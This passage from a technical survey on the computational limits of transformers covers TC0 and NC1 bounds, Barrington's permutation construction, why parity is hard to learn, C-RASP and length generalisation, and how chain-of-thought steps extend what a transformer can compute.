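and divides by the length. The denominator 70 is $2 \times 5 \times 7$, so positions 1, 3 and 4 hold the ones. A single fraction thus stores the entire input, and the feed-forward function can look up the answer. Floating-point numbers prevent this, because their denominators are powers of 2 and a sum of $n$ of them still has only about $\log n$ bits.

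No real feed-forward network could decode such a fraction, and Chiang showed that exact fractions don't help without an unrealistic feed-forward function. Putting $n$ fractions over a common denominator makes the numbers up to about $n$ times longer, so after $L$ layers their length in bits is on the order of $n^L$ times the length of the positional encodings. Constant-depth threshold circuits can add, multiply and divide numbers of this length, so averaging hard attention with rational weights and no layer normalisation stays in TC0 without any rounding.

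Soft attention can't be exact in the same way, because exponentials generally have infinitely many digits. Chiang proved that it stays in TC0 if each number has polynomially many bits. The sum is again the hard part, because the exponentials may differ enormously in size. Chiang's circuit groups terms of similar size into blocks and adds each block exactly. The gaps between blocks are so wide that the largest nonzero block determines the sum, except that the sign of the next one may affect the rounding.

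The result also covers exact soft attention if the margin doesn't shrink too quickly. A language is in TC0 if a transformer recognises it with a margin of at least $2^{-n^k}$ for some fixed $k$. With $k = 2$ and an input of 100 symbols, this allows margins as small as $2^{-10{,}000}$. Chiang and Cholak's parity network has a far larger margin, about $1.5/n^2$.

Lower precision puts a tighter limit on what transformers can compute. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses AC0 as the bound for transformers with constant precision, and that bound would exclude parity. Whether it applies depends on where the rounding happens, because a network that rounds its activations but not the sums inside attention can still count.

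### Turning a formula into a list of rearrangements

To prove that composing rearrangements of five objects is as hard as anything in NC1, David Barrington translated formulas into lists of rearrangements in the 1980s. The translation needs only two rearrangements, A and B, and their reverses:

| An object at place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes under A to | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
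| goes under B to | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| goes under "A, B, undo A, undo B" to | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Now suppose we do A and its reverse only if a bit $x$ is true, and B and its reverse only if a bit $y$ is true. If $x$ is false, only B and "undo B" remain, so every object returns to its starting place. The same happens if $y$ is false. If both are true, the objects end up as in the last row. The four steps therefore compute "$x$ and $y$".

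The last row is a single cycle through all five places (1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 1), like A and B. After renumbering the places, we can use the four-step list in place of A or B in a larger formula. To compute "not", we append one fixed rearrangement that undoes the result for "true", so that only "true" now leaves every object in place. We can build "or" from "and" and "not".

Each level of the formula multiplies the length of the list by four, so ten levels give about a million entries. Any formula of $n$ symbols can be rewritten as an equivalent one whose number of levels grows only like $\log n$, so the list stays polynomially long. If constant-depth threshold circuits could compose such lists, they could solve every problem in NC1.

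With four objects or fewer, repeating the construction eventually fails. Starting from all 24 rearrangements of four objects, the pattern "A, B, undo A, undo B" generates only 12. Applying it to those 12 generates four, and applying it to those four leaves only "do nothing". Algebraists call a system that shrinks to "do nothing" in this way *solvable*. With five objects, the set shrinks from 120 to 60 and then stops shrinking. Parity corresponds to rearranging two objects, for which the pattern always does nothing.

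The same distinction applies to regular languages. Barrington and colleagues proved in 1992 that every regular language is either NC1-complete or in ACC0, the class recognised by AC0 circuits with added gates that count modulo a fixed number. Chiang notes that averaging hard attention, with suitable positional encodings, recognises every regular language in ACC0. It can't recognise the others unless TC0 equals NC1, so the classification of regular languages for this kind of attention is nearly complete.

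| Task | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Parity | TC0 |
| Matching brackets of several types, at any depth | TC0 |
| Composing rearrangements of four objects | ACC0, so also TC0 |
| Evaluating formulas with a fixed limit on nesting, counting each "not" as a level | AC0, so also TC0 |
| Composing rearrangements of five objects | NC1-complete |
| Evaluating formulas with any nesting | NC1-complete |

Limiting the depth of nesting makes a large difference to what transformers can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal built transformers that read the description of a threshold circuit and its input bits, then compute the circuit's output. The construction works for circuits of any size, as long as their depth stays within a fixed limit.

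The true formulas also form a context-free language, because a grammar can use one symbol for true subformulas and another for false ones. So unless TC0 equals NC1, fixed transformers can't recognise every context-free language. If the grammar is part of the input, the problem becomes as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

### Combining neighbours in pairs

A transformer can solve all these tasks if its number of layers grows like $\log n$. It uses the same tournament that computes parity by combining bits in pairs, but must store more than one bit for each block of symbols.

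As an example, take five places in a circle and two symbols. The symbol r moves every object on by one place, from 1 to 2 and so on, and from 5 back to 1. The symbol s swaps the objects at places 1 and 2. Together they can produce all 120 rearrangements, so tracking an object is one of the hard tasks. We can write the effect of a block of symbols as five digits, which give the final places of the objects that started at places 1 to 5. The effect of r is 23451 and that of s is 21345. For the string rsrrsrsr, the method goes as follows:

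| Round | Symbols per block | Effect of each block, from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23451, 21345, 23451, 23451, 21345, 23451, 21345, 23451 |
| 1 | 2 | 13452, 34512, 32451, 32451 |
| 2 | 4 | 35124, 42513 |
| 3 | 8 | 53421 |

We combine the first two blocks of round 1 by following each object through both. The object at place 2 goes to place 3 under 13452 and then to place 5 under 34512, so the second digit of the result is 5. After three rounds, the first digit is 5, so an object starting at place 1 ends at place 5. Reading the string one symbol at a time gives the same answer in eight steps.

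In a transformer, the last position of each block stores the block's effect. In each round, this position attends to the last position of the block's left half to read that half's effect. The feed-forward network then combines the effects of the two halves, using a table with $120 \times 120 = 14{,}400$ entries. The table and the vectors stay the same size as the input gets longer, so only the number of rounds has to grow. The method also works with a causal mask, because each position only needs to read earlier ones.

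Soft attention can carry out these lookups too. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) shows that if the scores have a large enough margin and the numbers have about $\log n$ bits, a slightly modified soft attention unit gives exactly the same output as averaging hard attention.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proved that transformers can simulate any finite-state machine with depth logarithmic in the input length, and with constant depth when the machine's algebra is solvable. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2025 that repeating the same block of layers about $\log n$ times on an input of length $n$ is enough to recognise any given regular language, so a model with a fixed number of parameters can handle inputs of every length.

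Formulas can be nested almost as deeply as they are long, and evaluating one like $1 \wedge (0 \vee (1 \wedge (\dots)))$ from the innermost bracket outward takes one round per level. But if we replace a bracket with a gap, the rest of the formula is a function of one bit. "$1 \wedge$ gap" returns the bit unchanged, "$0 \wedge$ gap" always returns 0, and "$1 \vee$ gap" always returns 1. Neighbouring functions combine in pairs, as blocks of rearrangements do, so each round halves the chain and 1,000 levels take 10 rounds. Formulas with many branches need a mixture of evaluating brackets and combining functions, but the number of rounds still grows like $\log n$.

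The same idea works for context-free grammars, but it requires much more memory. The pieces are now phrases with a gap. Joining an outer phrase to an inner one involves six positions (the two ends of the outer phrase, the two ends of its gap, and the two ends of the gap that remains), so there are about $n^6$ possible joins. Jerad, Svete and colleagues showed in 2026 that a transformer can recognise any context-free language if it repeats its layers about $\log n$ times and receives about $n^6$ *padding tokens*, blank symbols it can use as extra workspace. For a sentence of 20 words, that is 64 million tokens. Grammars that give every sentence only one structure need about $n^3$ tokens, or 8,000 for the same sentence.

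Padding is also useful without repeated layers. A polynomial-size circuit may have $n^5$ gates, but a transformer has only $n$ positions to store intermediate results. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that fixed transformers with averaging hard attention and polynomially many padding tokens recognise exactly the languages in TC0. If these transformers also repeat their layers about $\log n$ times, they recognise exactly the languages in TC1, the class for threshold circuits of logarithmic depth, which contains NC1.

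### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits on fixed transformers don't depend on whether TC0 equals NC1. One concerns the *permanent* of a matrix, which is the sum of the products from every way of picking one entry in each row and column. For a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, it is $ad + bc$. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that TC0 circuits can't compute the permanent if a very fast algorithm can describe the circuit for each length. As Strobl and colleagues report, Merrill and Sabharwal later showed that such an algorithm can describe the TC0 circuits that simulate soft attention with logarithmic precision. A fixed transformer with that precision therefore can't compute the permanent at every length. However, the permanent is far harder than anything in NC1, so we learn little about nested structure from this limit.

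In the function composition task, the input contains tables for $L$ functions and a starting value, and the network must apply the functions in turn. In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved that a transformer with $L$ layers and a causal mask needs width that grows like some power of $n$ to do this, whereas a much narrower network can do it with $L + 1$ layers. Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) call this a breakthrough in *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, because earlier techniques worked mainly for single layers. It follows that no fixed transformer with a causal mask can compose arbitrarily many functions.

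This limit depends on the mask. Without one, each entry in the first table can look up its value in the second, so one layer merges the two. Other pairs of tables merge at the same time, so $L$ functions take about $\log_2 L$ layers. With the mask, tables written in order of application can't merge this way, because the first can't attend to the second. The theorem also requires large tables, so it doesn't cover rearrangements of five objects. It doesn't separate TC0 from NC1 either, since constant-depth circuits can compose any fixed number of functions.

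Andy Yang, Michaël Cadilhac and David Chiang proved in 2025 that extra layers also help with simpler operations. They studied transformers that round their activations to a fixed precision but compute exactly inside attention. These transformers recognise the same languages as programs in C-RASP, the programming language based on counting earlier positions, and the number of layers corresponds to how deeply the counting operations are nested. For every depth, some languages need one more layer. The result holds for soft attention without assumptions about circuits, but it does not establish how many layers a particular task needs.

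Experiments so far provide only modest support for depth limits on search. In *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 54 transformers on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With absolute positional encodings, deep networks beat wide ones in all 18 comparisons at medium and large scale, by up to 11.25 percentage points. With rotary encodings, the gap was below one point. Changing the encoding removed most of the advantage of depth, so depth can't be the main obstacle. Their theory also assumes that the number of layers limits the depth of the search tree a network can follow. They justify this with Hahn's result, but that result doesn't exclude the two-layer network that matches brackets at any depth.

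### Is NC1 larger than TC0?

The question was still open in November 2026. That month, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* called it a major open problem to show that some explicit function needs more than polynomially many gates in threshold circuits of depth two. A proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would solve that problem, because some function in NC1 would then need more than polynomially many gates at every constant depth, including two.

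Known lower bounds are far from this. Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM ◦ THR and THR ◦ THR*, found a function that needs nearly $n^3$ wires at depth two, but computing this function seems to be much harder than any problem in NC1. For deeper circuits the bounds are weaker still. According to *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked in August 2026, parity needs about

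$$n^{1 + c^{-d}}$$

wires at depth $d$, with $c \approx 2.41$. At depth 10, the exponent is only 1.00015.

A slightly better lower bound would be enough to show that TC0 differs from NC1. Suppose that threshold circuits of constant depth could compose $n$ rearrangements with $n^3$ wires. We could then cut the list into $n^{0.9}$ blocks of $n^{0.1}$ rearrangements each. Every block needs $n^{0.3}$ wires, so one round needs $n^{1.2}$ wires in total, and ten rounds compose the whole list. Smaller blocks bring the exponent as close to 1 as we like but require more depth. The same argument works for any polynomial in place of $n^3$. A proof that composing rearrangements needs $n^{1.01}$ wires at every constant depth would therefore show that no polynomial size is enough, which would separate the two classes.

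The list of open problems gives two versions of this, both for NC1-complete functions. Proving that evaluating formulas takes at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ wires, with the same positive $\varepsilon$ at every depth, would separate the classes. So would proving a bound of the same form as the one for parity, $n^{1+c^{-d}}$ wires at depth $d$, for every $c$ above 1 at all sufficiently large depths. With $c = 1.1$, the exponent at depth 10 would be about 1.39.

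The *natural proofs barrier* helps explain why nobody has managed this. Most known lower-bound proofs identify a property that an efficient test can detect, that random functions usually have, and that functions with small circuits lack. But TC0 can compute functions that apparently no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. If so, a proof that separates TC0 from a larger class cannot rely on a property of this kind.

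Neither VP ≠ VNP nor the other complexity results of autumn 2026 settle the question. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes far longer than polynomial time, and none of the limits on transformers here depends on that hypothesis. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't be enough, since TC0 and NC1 both lie inside P. Fortnow also wrote on 3 December, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), that there are no good approaches to P versus NP.

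If TC0 and NC1 were equal, fixed transformers with enough padding could evaluate formulas of any length, provided that simple algorithms could generate the circuits. The padding might have to be enormous, and the equality alone wouldn't show that a fixed transformer could evaluate these formulas without it.

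## What training finds on parity and nested languages

Chiang and Cholak, Yao and colleagues and others chose the weights of their parity and bracket networks by hand. Training by gradient descent instead starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps that reduce the error on a set of examples. The trained network may fit the examples without following any general rule, so most experimenters check by training on short strings and testing on longer ones.

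### Parity and counting in early experiments

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small transformers on 27 languages in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. The networks had at most four layers, four heads and 32 numbers per position. The parity training set contained 10,000 strings of up to 50 bits. At every position the network had to list the symbols that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every list was right, so guessing scores close to zero.

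Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks of several types on 15 tasks, using strings of up to 40 symbols. The networks trained on parity gave one answer per string, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

| | Training lengths | Test lengths | Transformer | LSTM | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues | up to 50 | up to 50 | 68.7% | 100% | near 0% |
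| Bhattamishra and colleagues | up to 50 | 51–100 | 0.0% | 100% | near 0% |
| Delétang and colleagues | up to 40 | 41–500 | 52.0% | 100% | 50% |

The first study averaged the five best configurations, and the second took the best of ten random starts and tried five kinds of positional encoding, so these failures don't come from one unlucky run.

Transformers did much better at counting. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers trained on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols made no mistakes on strings of up to 150. They also tried a language that interleaves two kinds of bracket that need not nest within each other, so "([)]" is correct. On strings of 101 to 150 symbols, networks with a causal mask and no positional encodings scored 93 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for absolute encodings and 4 per cent for relative ones. Gradient descent found the averaging method for Dyck-1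 without help. In a network that generalised, the attention weights were almost uniform, and the attention outputs had a correlation of about 0.99 with the nesting depth divided by the length.

Sometimes the positional encoding already contains the information a task needs. On even-length strings of a's, an encoding that alternates between 1 and −1 gave perfect scores on longer strings, while the standard encodings failed. The same encoding scored zero when the length had to be a multiple of four.

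Nested tasks were harder. In the tests by Delétang and colleagues, transformers scored 32.5 per cent on modular arithmetic with brackets, where guessing scores 20 per cent. A recurrent network with a built-in stack scored 96.1 per cent. They suspected that the transformers did poorly because positional encodings take values on long strings that did not occur in training. In one task, the first-layer activations at length 50 looked like those at length 40, but at length 150 they were completely different.

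### Why sensitive networks are easy to break

Chiang and Cholak noticed that a slight change to one weight ruins their parity network. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin later proved that, under fairly general conditions, every transformer with a highly sensitive output has this weakness on long inputs.

They measured it with a quantity called *average direction sharpness*. Take a network $T$ with weights $\theta$ and add a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ to all the weights except the positional encodings. The sharpness is the squared change in the output, averaged over all bit strings $x$ of length $n$ and all directions of $\Delta$:

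$$S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\,\bigl(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose that the network outputs +1 or −1 and that its vectors have more than 12 times as many entries as it has layers. If $as_n$ is the average sensitivity of its output on $n$ bits, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n}{n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

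where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ the width. The last term is tiny for wide networks. Parity has $as_n = n$, so its sharpness is at least about 1, the error of a network that ignores its input and always answers 0, halfway between the two labels. Majority's sensitivity grows only like $\sqrt n$, so the bound tends to zero and implies nothing.

At any fixed sequence length, a small enough perturbation is harmless, but a perturbation of any fixed size, however small, breaks the parity computation once the sequence is long enough.

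The proof depends on layer normalisation. A fixed network can compute parity only if something magnifies the shrinking effect of a single bit. Let Blowup be the product, over the layers, of one plus the largest factor by which normalisation magnifies a vector, and let $C$ be a constant that depends on the size of the weights and encodings. Hahn and Rofin showed that

$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{Blowup}^2\bigr] \;\ge\; \frac{as_n}{\sqrt{n\log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

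with $H$ heads per layer. At 1,000 bits, the main term on the right is about 12 for parity and 0.3 for majority. At a million bits it is about 270 for parity and 0.2 for majority. A parity network must therefore have ever larger weights or ever stronger magnification.

Normalisation magnifies a vector strongly only when its entries are almost equal, and random noise easily makes them unequal. In Chiang and Cholak's network, for example, the vector entering the last normalisation on a 999-bit input has two entries of about ±0.0000015 and zeros elsewhere. Noise of 0.001 in each entry is hundreds of times larger, so the rescaled vector is almost entirely noise. The noise doesn't depend on the input, so the network gives nearly every string the same answer.

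The same calculation shows that almost every network near a given point in weight space has limited sensitivity. Highly sensitive networks therefore occupy a tiny volume, and a random starting point is very unlikely to be close to one. Training may miss them too, because gradient descent is noisy and tends to settle where small changes in the weights raise the loss only slightly. Hahn and Rofin proved only the claims about weight space, not the one about training.

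Their theorem is also limited to networks that have no causal mask and whose $C$ stays bounded. It doesn't apply to the four-layer parity network described earlier, because that network's positional encodings grow like $i^{10}$.

### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer, two-head transformers on parity, majority, FIRST and the mean of the bits, at each length from 4 to 30, with ten random starts per case. They then measured sharpness by adding random noise to the weights. For parity, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and reached the theoretical value of 1 at around 30 bits. It rose by 0.0018 per bit for majority and 0.00006 for FIRST.

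These numbers cover only the runs that converged, so they describe the parity networks that training found and don't show how often it failed. Across 39 successful runs at length 25, the sharpness shot up just as the loss fell to zero. The runs also showed the predicted trade-off between weight size and magnification, and for parity at least one of the two had to grow as the strings got longer.

In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin kept the length at 10 and used random functions instead of parity. They trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings and recorded their answers on the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the original ones, and new networks trained to reproduce them reached flatter minima. So the preference for insensitive functions also affects what a transformer infers about unseen strings of a length it was trained on.

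### Programs that only count

A network may fit every string of up to 50 bits and still fail on strings of 100. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proposed a way to predict when this happens. They expect a causal transformer to generalise to longer inputs if a program in C-RASP can do the task.

Each line of a C-RASP program computes a yes-or-no value or a whole number at every position. The program can check which symbol is at the position, combine yes-or-no values, and count the positions so far at which some value is "yes". It can also add, subtract and compare counts held at the same position. A program for Dyck-1 takes four steps:

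1. Count the opening brackets so far and the closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position if there are more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. Count the marked positions so far.
4. At the end, accept if this count is zero and the two counts from step 1 are equal.

An extended version adds tests of a position's remainder modulo a fixed number and tests that look a fixed distance back. Huang and colleagues link the plain version to transformers without positional encodings and the extended version to transformers with learned ones.

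Their theorem describes an idealised learner. For each $n$, the learner considers transformers that accept inputs of up to $n$ symbols and are correct on every input of length up to $n/2$. It picks one that is almost as simple as possible, where simplicity combines the numbers of layers and heads, the size and precision of the weights, and a penalty for attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then for all large enough $n$ the chosen network is correct on all inputs up to length $n$. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many different algorithms, and the learner rejects each wrong one once the training strings reach a length at which it makes a mistake.

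The theorem gives no value for the $n$ at which this begins, and it doesn't guarantee failure when no program exists. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains why failure is still likely. A transformer can represent such a task only if its size or weights grow as inputs get longer, and a learner biased toward simple solutions will learn a different one.

### Why parity has no program

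Huang and colleagues first consider strings that repeat a single letter, such as aaaa. Without position tests, a program compares only counts that grow steadily with the position $i$, apart from an irregular start. A comparison such as $3i + 2 \ge 5i - 40$ is true up to $i = 21$ and false from then on. A program makes finitely many such comparisons, so its answer stops changing once the string is long enough. So no plain program can tell even lengths from odd ones.

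Suppose that an extended program computes parity. Let $s$ be a multiple of every modulus in the program and larger than every distance it looks back. If the moduli are 2 and 4 and the largest distance is 3, $s$ can be 4. Consider strings that repeat a block of $s$ zeros, a 1, and $s-1$ zeros, which is 00001000 when $s=4$. The positions of the 1s all have the same remainder for each modulus, and no look-back reaches from one 1 to another, so the position tests return the same results in every block.

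We can therefore replace each block with a single letter and the program with a plain one. The new program would decide whether the number of letters is even, which no plain program can do.

The hand-built parity networks avoid this obstacle by comparing the total number of ones with each position's index. Under a causal mask, only the last position has the total. C-RASP can't compare a count held at one position with a number held at another.

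### Predicted and observed results

Huang and colleagues trained causal transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150, on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. They averaged five runs that were perfect on the training lengths. For the hardest tasks, they instead used a 12-layer network and kept every run. The table shows some of the results, and its final column is for networks with learned positional encodings.

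| Task | Plain program? | Program with position tests? | Generalised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |
| Sorting | yes | yes | yes |
| Brackets of one type, depth at most 12 | yes | yes | yes |
| Strings of even length | no | yes | yes |
| No three zeros in a row | no | yes | yes |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | no | yes | yes |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | no | no | no |
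| Adding binary numbers | no | no | no |
| The last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | no | no | no |
| Number of ones minus number of zeros divisible by 3 | no | no | no |
| Parity | no | no | no |

Networks generalised on all 13 regular languages that have a program and failed on all four that don't. Networks without positional encodings succeeded wherever a plain program exists. Older classifications predict these results less well. Networks generalise on majority, which is outside AC0, but not on addition, which is inside it. They also failed on the star-free language in which the last symbol other than 2 is a 0, probably for the same reason that they struggle with flip-flop.

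The two studies got opposite results on brackets with a depth limit. Bhattamishra and colleagues' networks scored 1.5 per cent on longer strings at depth 12. They argued that transformers with a causal mask and no positional encodings can't handle a limit above 1, because every position in a run of opening brackets computes the same average. But Huang and colleagues put a start marker before each string. The marker's share of the average shrinks as the run grows, so the network can use it to track how many brackets have passed. Their networks also had 128 numbers per position and trained on fresh strings in each batch. Any of these differences could have helped.

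Huang and colleagues shifted every training string by a random offset, so that the network trained on all the positional encodings that appeared in the test. It still failed on parity, so unfamiliar encodings, which Delétang and colleagues blamed, can't be the whole explanation.

The parity networks with learned encodings were perfect on strings of up to 50 bits. The training strings may have made this easier, because Huang and colleagues drew the number of ones uniformly from 0 to the string's length. With random bits, the count would nearly always be close to half the length, so the network would have to tell neighbouring counts apart from the start of training.

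### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly supports the C-RASP rule. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that transformers tend to fail at longer lengths on tasks outside C-RASP. Li and Cotterell were more pessimistic about regular languages inside C-RASP, but *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) points out that they tested only three such languages. They also trained classifiers on correct and incorrect strings, while the other studies trained networks to predict the next symbol. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* tested more languages with next-symbol prediction and found that transformers do generalise to longer strings.

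Networks now generalise to inputs much longer than those they were trained on for some easy tasks, including FIRST and majority, which both have short C-RASP programs. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), transformers with positional encodings averaged 100 per cent on FIRST over 20 random starts, at about ten times the longest training length. Chiang and Cholak's networks had never reached 100 per cent on that task at 1,000 bits. On majority, networks without positional encodings scored between 83 and 91 per cent at the same ratio of test length to training length.

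Newer positional encodings are unlikely to help with parity. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) explains that ALiBi, which lowers attention scores with distance, amounts to adding local look-backs to C-RASP. In theory, rotary encodings can act as tests of the remainder when a position is divided by a fixed number, although real implementations behave more like look-backs over a fixed distance and may harm generalisation. The proof that no C-RASP program computes parity already allows for both kinds of test. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which leaving out positional encodings worked best for longer inputs, but this doesn't help with parity either.

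### Learning a grammar with seven levels

Training succeeds more often on nested languages when the depth is limited and the test strings are no longer than the training strings. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained transformers on artificial context-free grammars designed to be hard to parse. Each grammar has seven levels, from a root symbol down to the letters of the string. Every rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, so a string can have up to $3^6 = 729$ letters. The hardest grammars have only three symbols at each level below the root.

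With so few symbols, short fragments are ambiguous. In one grammar, 33112 could be the phrases 33 and 11 followed by the start of another phrase, or the phrases 331 and 12. Matched brackets don't have this ambiguity, because "()" is always a pair. A parser for these grammars has to consider many ways to divide the string and keep those that fit into a complete tree.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained networks with the design of GPT-2 small (12 layers, 12 heads and 768 numbers per position) on strings without their trees. Most of the time, the networks produced strings that followed the grammar perfectly, whether they continued a 50-letter prefix or started from nothing. A random continuation would almost never be valid. On the hardest grammar, the divergence between the network's next-letter probabilities and the true ones was 0.0046 per letter with absolute positional encodings and 0.0004 with relative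 ones.

Allen-Zhu and Li then looked for the parse tree in the networks' internal vectors. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums, to predict the symbol above each letter at each level of the tree.

| Level of the tree (hardest grammar) | Absolute encodings | Relative encodings | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the letters | 100% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Second | 97.6% | 97.5% | 49.9% |
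| Third | 94.3% | 94.8% | 44.6% |
| Fourth | 88.4% | 92.9% | 59.1% |
| Closest to the root | 85.9% | 93.5% | 68.6% |

A probe can read several of these symbols from the last letter of the phrase alone. DeBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words, did worse near the root (77.5 per cent), perhaps because it can usually guess a missing letter from its neighbours.

The attention patterns are consistent with dynamic programming, the textbook parsing algorithm. After Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the part of attention that depends only on distance, the last letter of a phrase attended most to the ends of the nearest neighbouring phrases. Dynamic programming needs this step because it builds longer phrases from shorter ones. For example, to establish that letters 1 to 9 form a phrase, it can combine a phrase on letters 1 to 4 with one on letters 5 to 9, so position 9 must read what position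 4 has stored.

This is good evidence that the networks represent the tree, but weaker evidence that they run that algorithm, because a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a variant whose attention was fixed in advance as uniform averages over windows of various lengths. It can't direct its attention to the ends of phrases, yet its divergence on the hardest grammar was 0.0011, a quarter of the divergence of the ordinary network with absolute encodings. Wen and colleagues had already found that networks with uniform attention did well on brackets.

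These results don't conflict with the limits on unbounded nesting. Each grammar generates finitely many strings, and the test strings come from the same source as the training strings, so the experiments don't test longer or deeper inputs.

### Three explanations for the failure on parity

Transformers might fail at parity because no fixed transformer computes it with a good enough margin, because training can't find the networks that do, or because training on short strings doesn't determine how a network handles long ones.

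The margin is a weak explanation for the difficulty of learning parity at the lengths in these experiments. Networks reached perfect scores at 50 bits, so an adequate margin is possible there, and the four-layer construction keeps a good margin at every length. The margin does matter indirectly, because ordinary attention dilutes each bit. A parity network therefore needs very large numbers or strong magnification, which make it hard for training to find.

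The difficulty of finding a solution during training best explains failures on the training strings themselves, such as the 68.7 per cent result in 2020 and the similar failure that Altabaa and colleagues reported in 2026. Hahn and Rofin's theorem gives a reason why the search is difficult and why it gets harder as strings get longer. They reported that they could not feasibly train comparable networks on parity strings of the much greater lengths they used for the other functions. If the only problem were that short strings are uninformative, training on long ones would solve it.

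To be perfect on strings of up to 50 bits, a network only has to store whether each count from 0 to 50 is odd or even, and the training strings contain nothing that contradicts this table. Search therefore can't explain why such a network fails at 150 bits. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) shows more generally that, for networks with one or two layers, the training strings must be long enough for the computation on a longer string to match the computation on some shorter one. The required length grows with the size of the weights. If a task needs ever-larger weights as strings get longer, there may be no sufficient training length.

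However, some learners can generalize from short strings. Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on strings of up to 40 bits, and the networks scored 100 per cent on strings of up to 500. For a recurrent network, one bit of state that flips at every 1 is about the simplest way to fit the data, and it works at every length. For a transformer, the table of counts is simpler than any rule that works at every length. I therefore think the failure beyond 50 bits comes from which solutions are simple for a transformer, and the failure on long training strings comes from the search.

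## Writing out intermediate steps

Every network described so far answers as soon as it has read the input. A language model can also write intermediate tokens first, called a *chain of thought*. It runs again after each token, on the input plus everything it has written so far, and answers at the end. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define a transformer with a chain of length $f(n)$ as one that writes $f(n)$ tokens after an input of length $n$, ending with its answer.

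Each new token takes another pass through the same network, and each pass can build on the results of earlier ones. A network with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can therefore carry out a calculation about $LT$ layers deep. For example, a two-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can reach a depth of about 2,000 layers. The TC0 limit on fixed transformers applies to a single pass, so it doesn't apply to the whole calculation when the number of tokens written can grow with the input.

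### Running parities

To compute the parity of 1011 step by step, the network can write the parity of each prefix.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity written so far | 0 (nothing yet) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Token written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last token is 1, so the number of ones is odd. At each step, the network needs only the parity it just wrote and the next input bit, and it writes 1 when they differ. This holds for inputs of any length. Amiri and colleagues note that a chain also greatly reduces the sharpness that Hahn and Rofin linked to the difficulty of learning parity.

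The network must still find the next bit. Once it has written $j$ parities, the latest token is at position $n + j$ and the bit it needs is $n - 1$ places back. That distance depends on the input length, so a head that always attends a fixed distance back works for only one length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, solve this with the layer-norm hash. One head averages over the start marker and the written tokens, from which the network can compute how many tokens it has written. A second head then attends to the input position with the same number.

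Their network can follow any finite automaton this way, writing one token per input symbol and a final one for the answer. In the earlier example, the string was rsrrsrsr, where r moves every object on by one of five places and s swaps the objects in places 1 and 2. For the object that starts at place 1, the chain is 2, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5. Longer strings require more layers with the tournament method and more tokens with the chain.

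### Arithmetic, one operation at a time

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied arithmetic expressions with brackets, evaluated modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. Each line of the chain of thought carries out one operation and copies the rest of the expression. Modulo 5, for example, $(1+2) \times 3 - 4$ becomes $3 \times 3 - 4$, then $4 - 4$, then 0.

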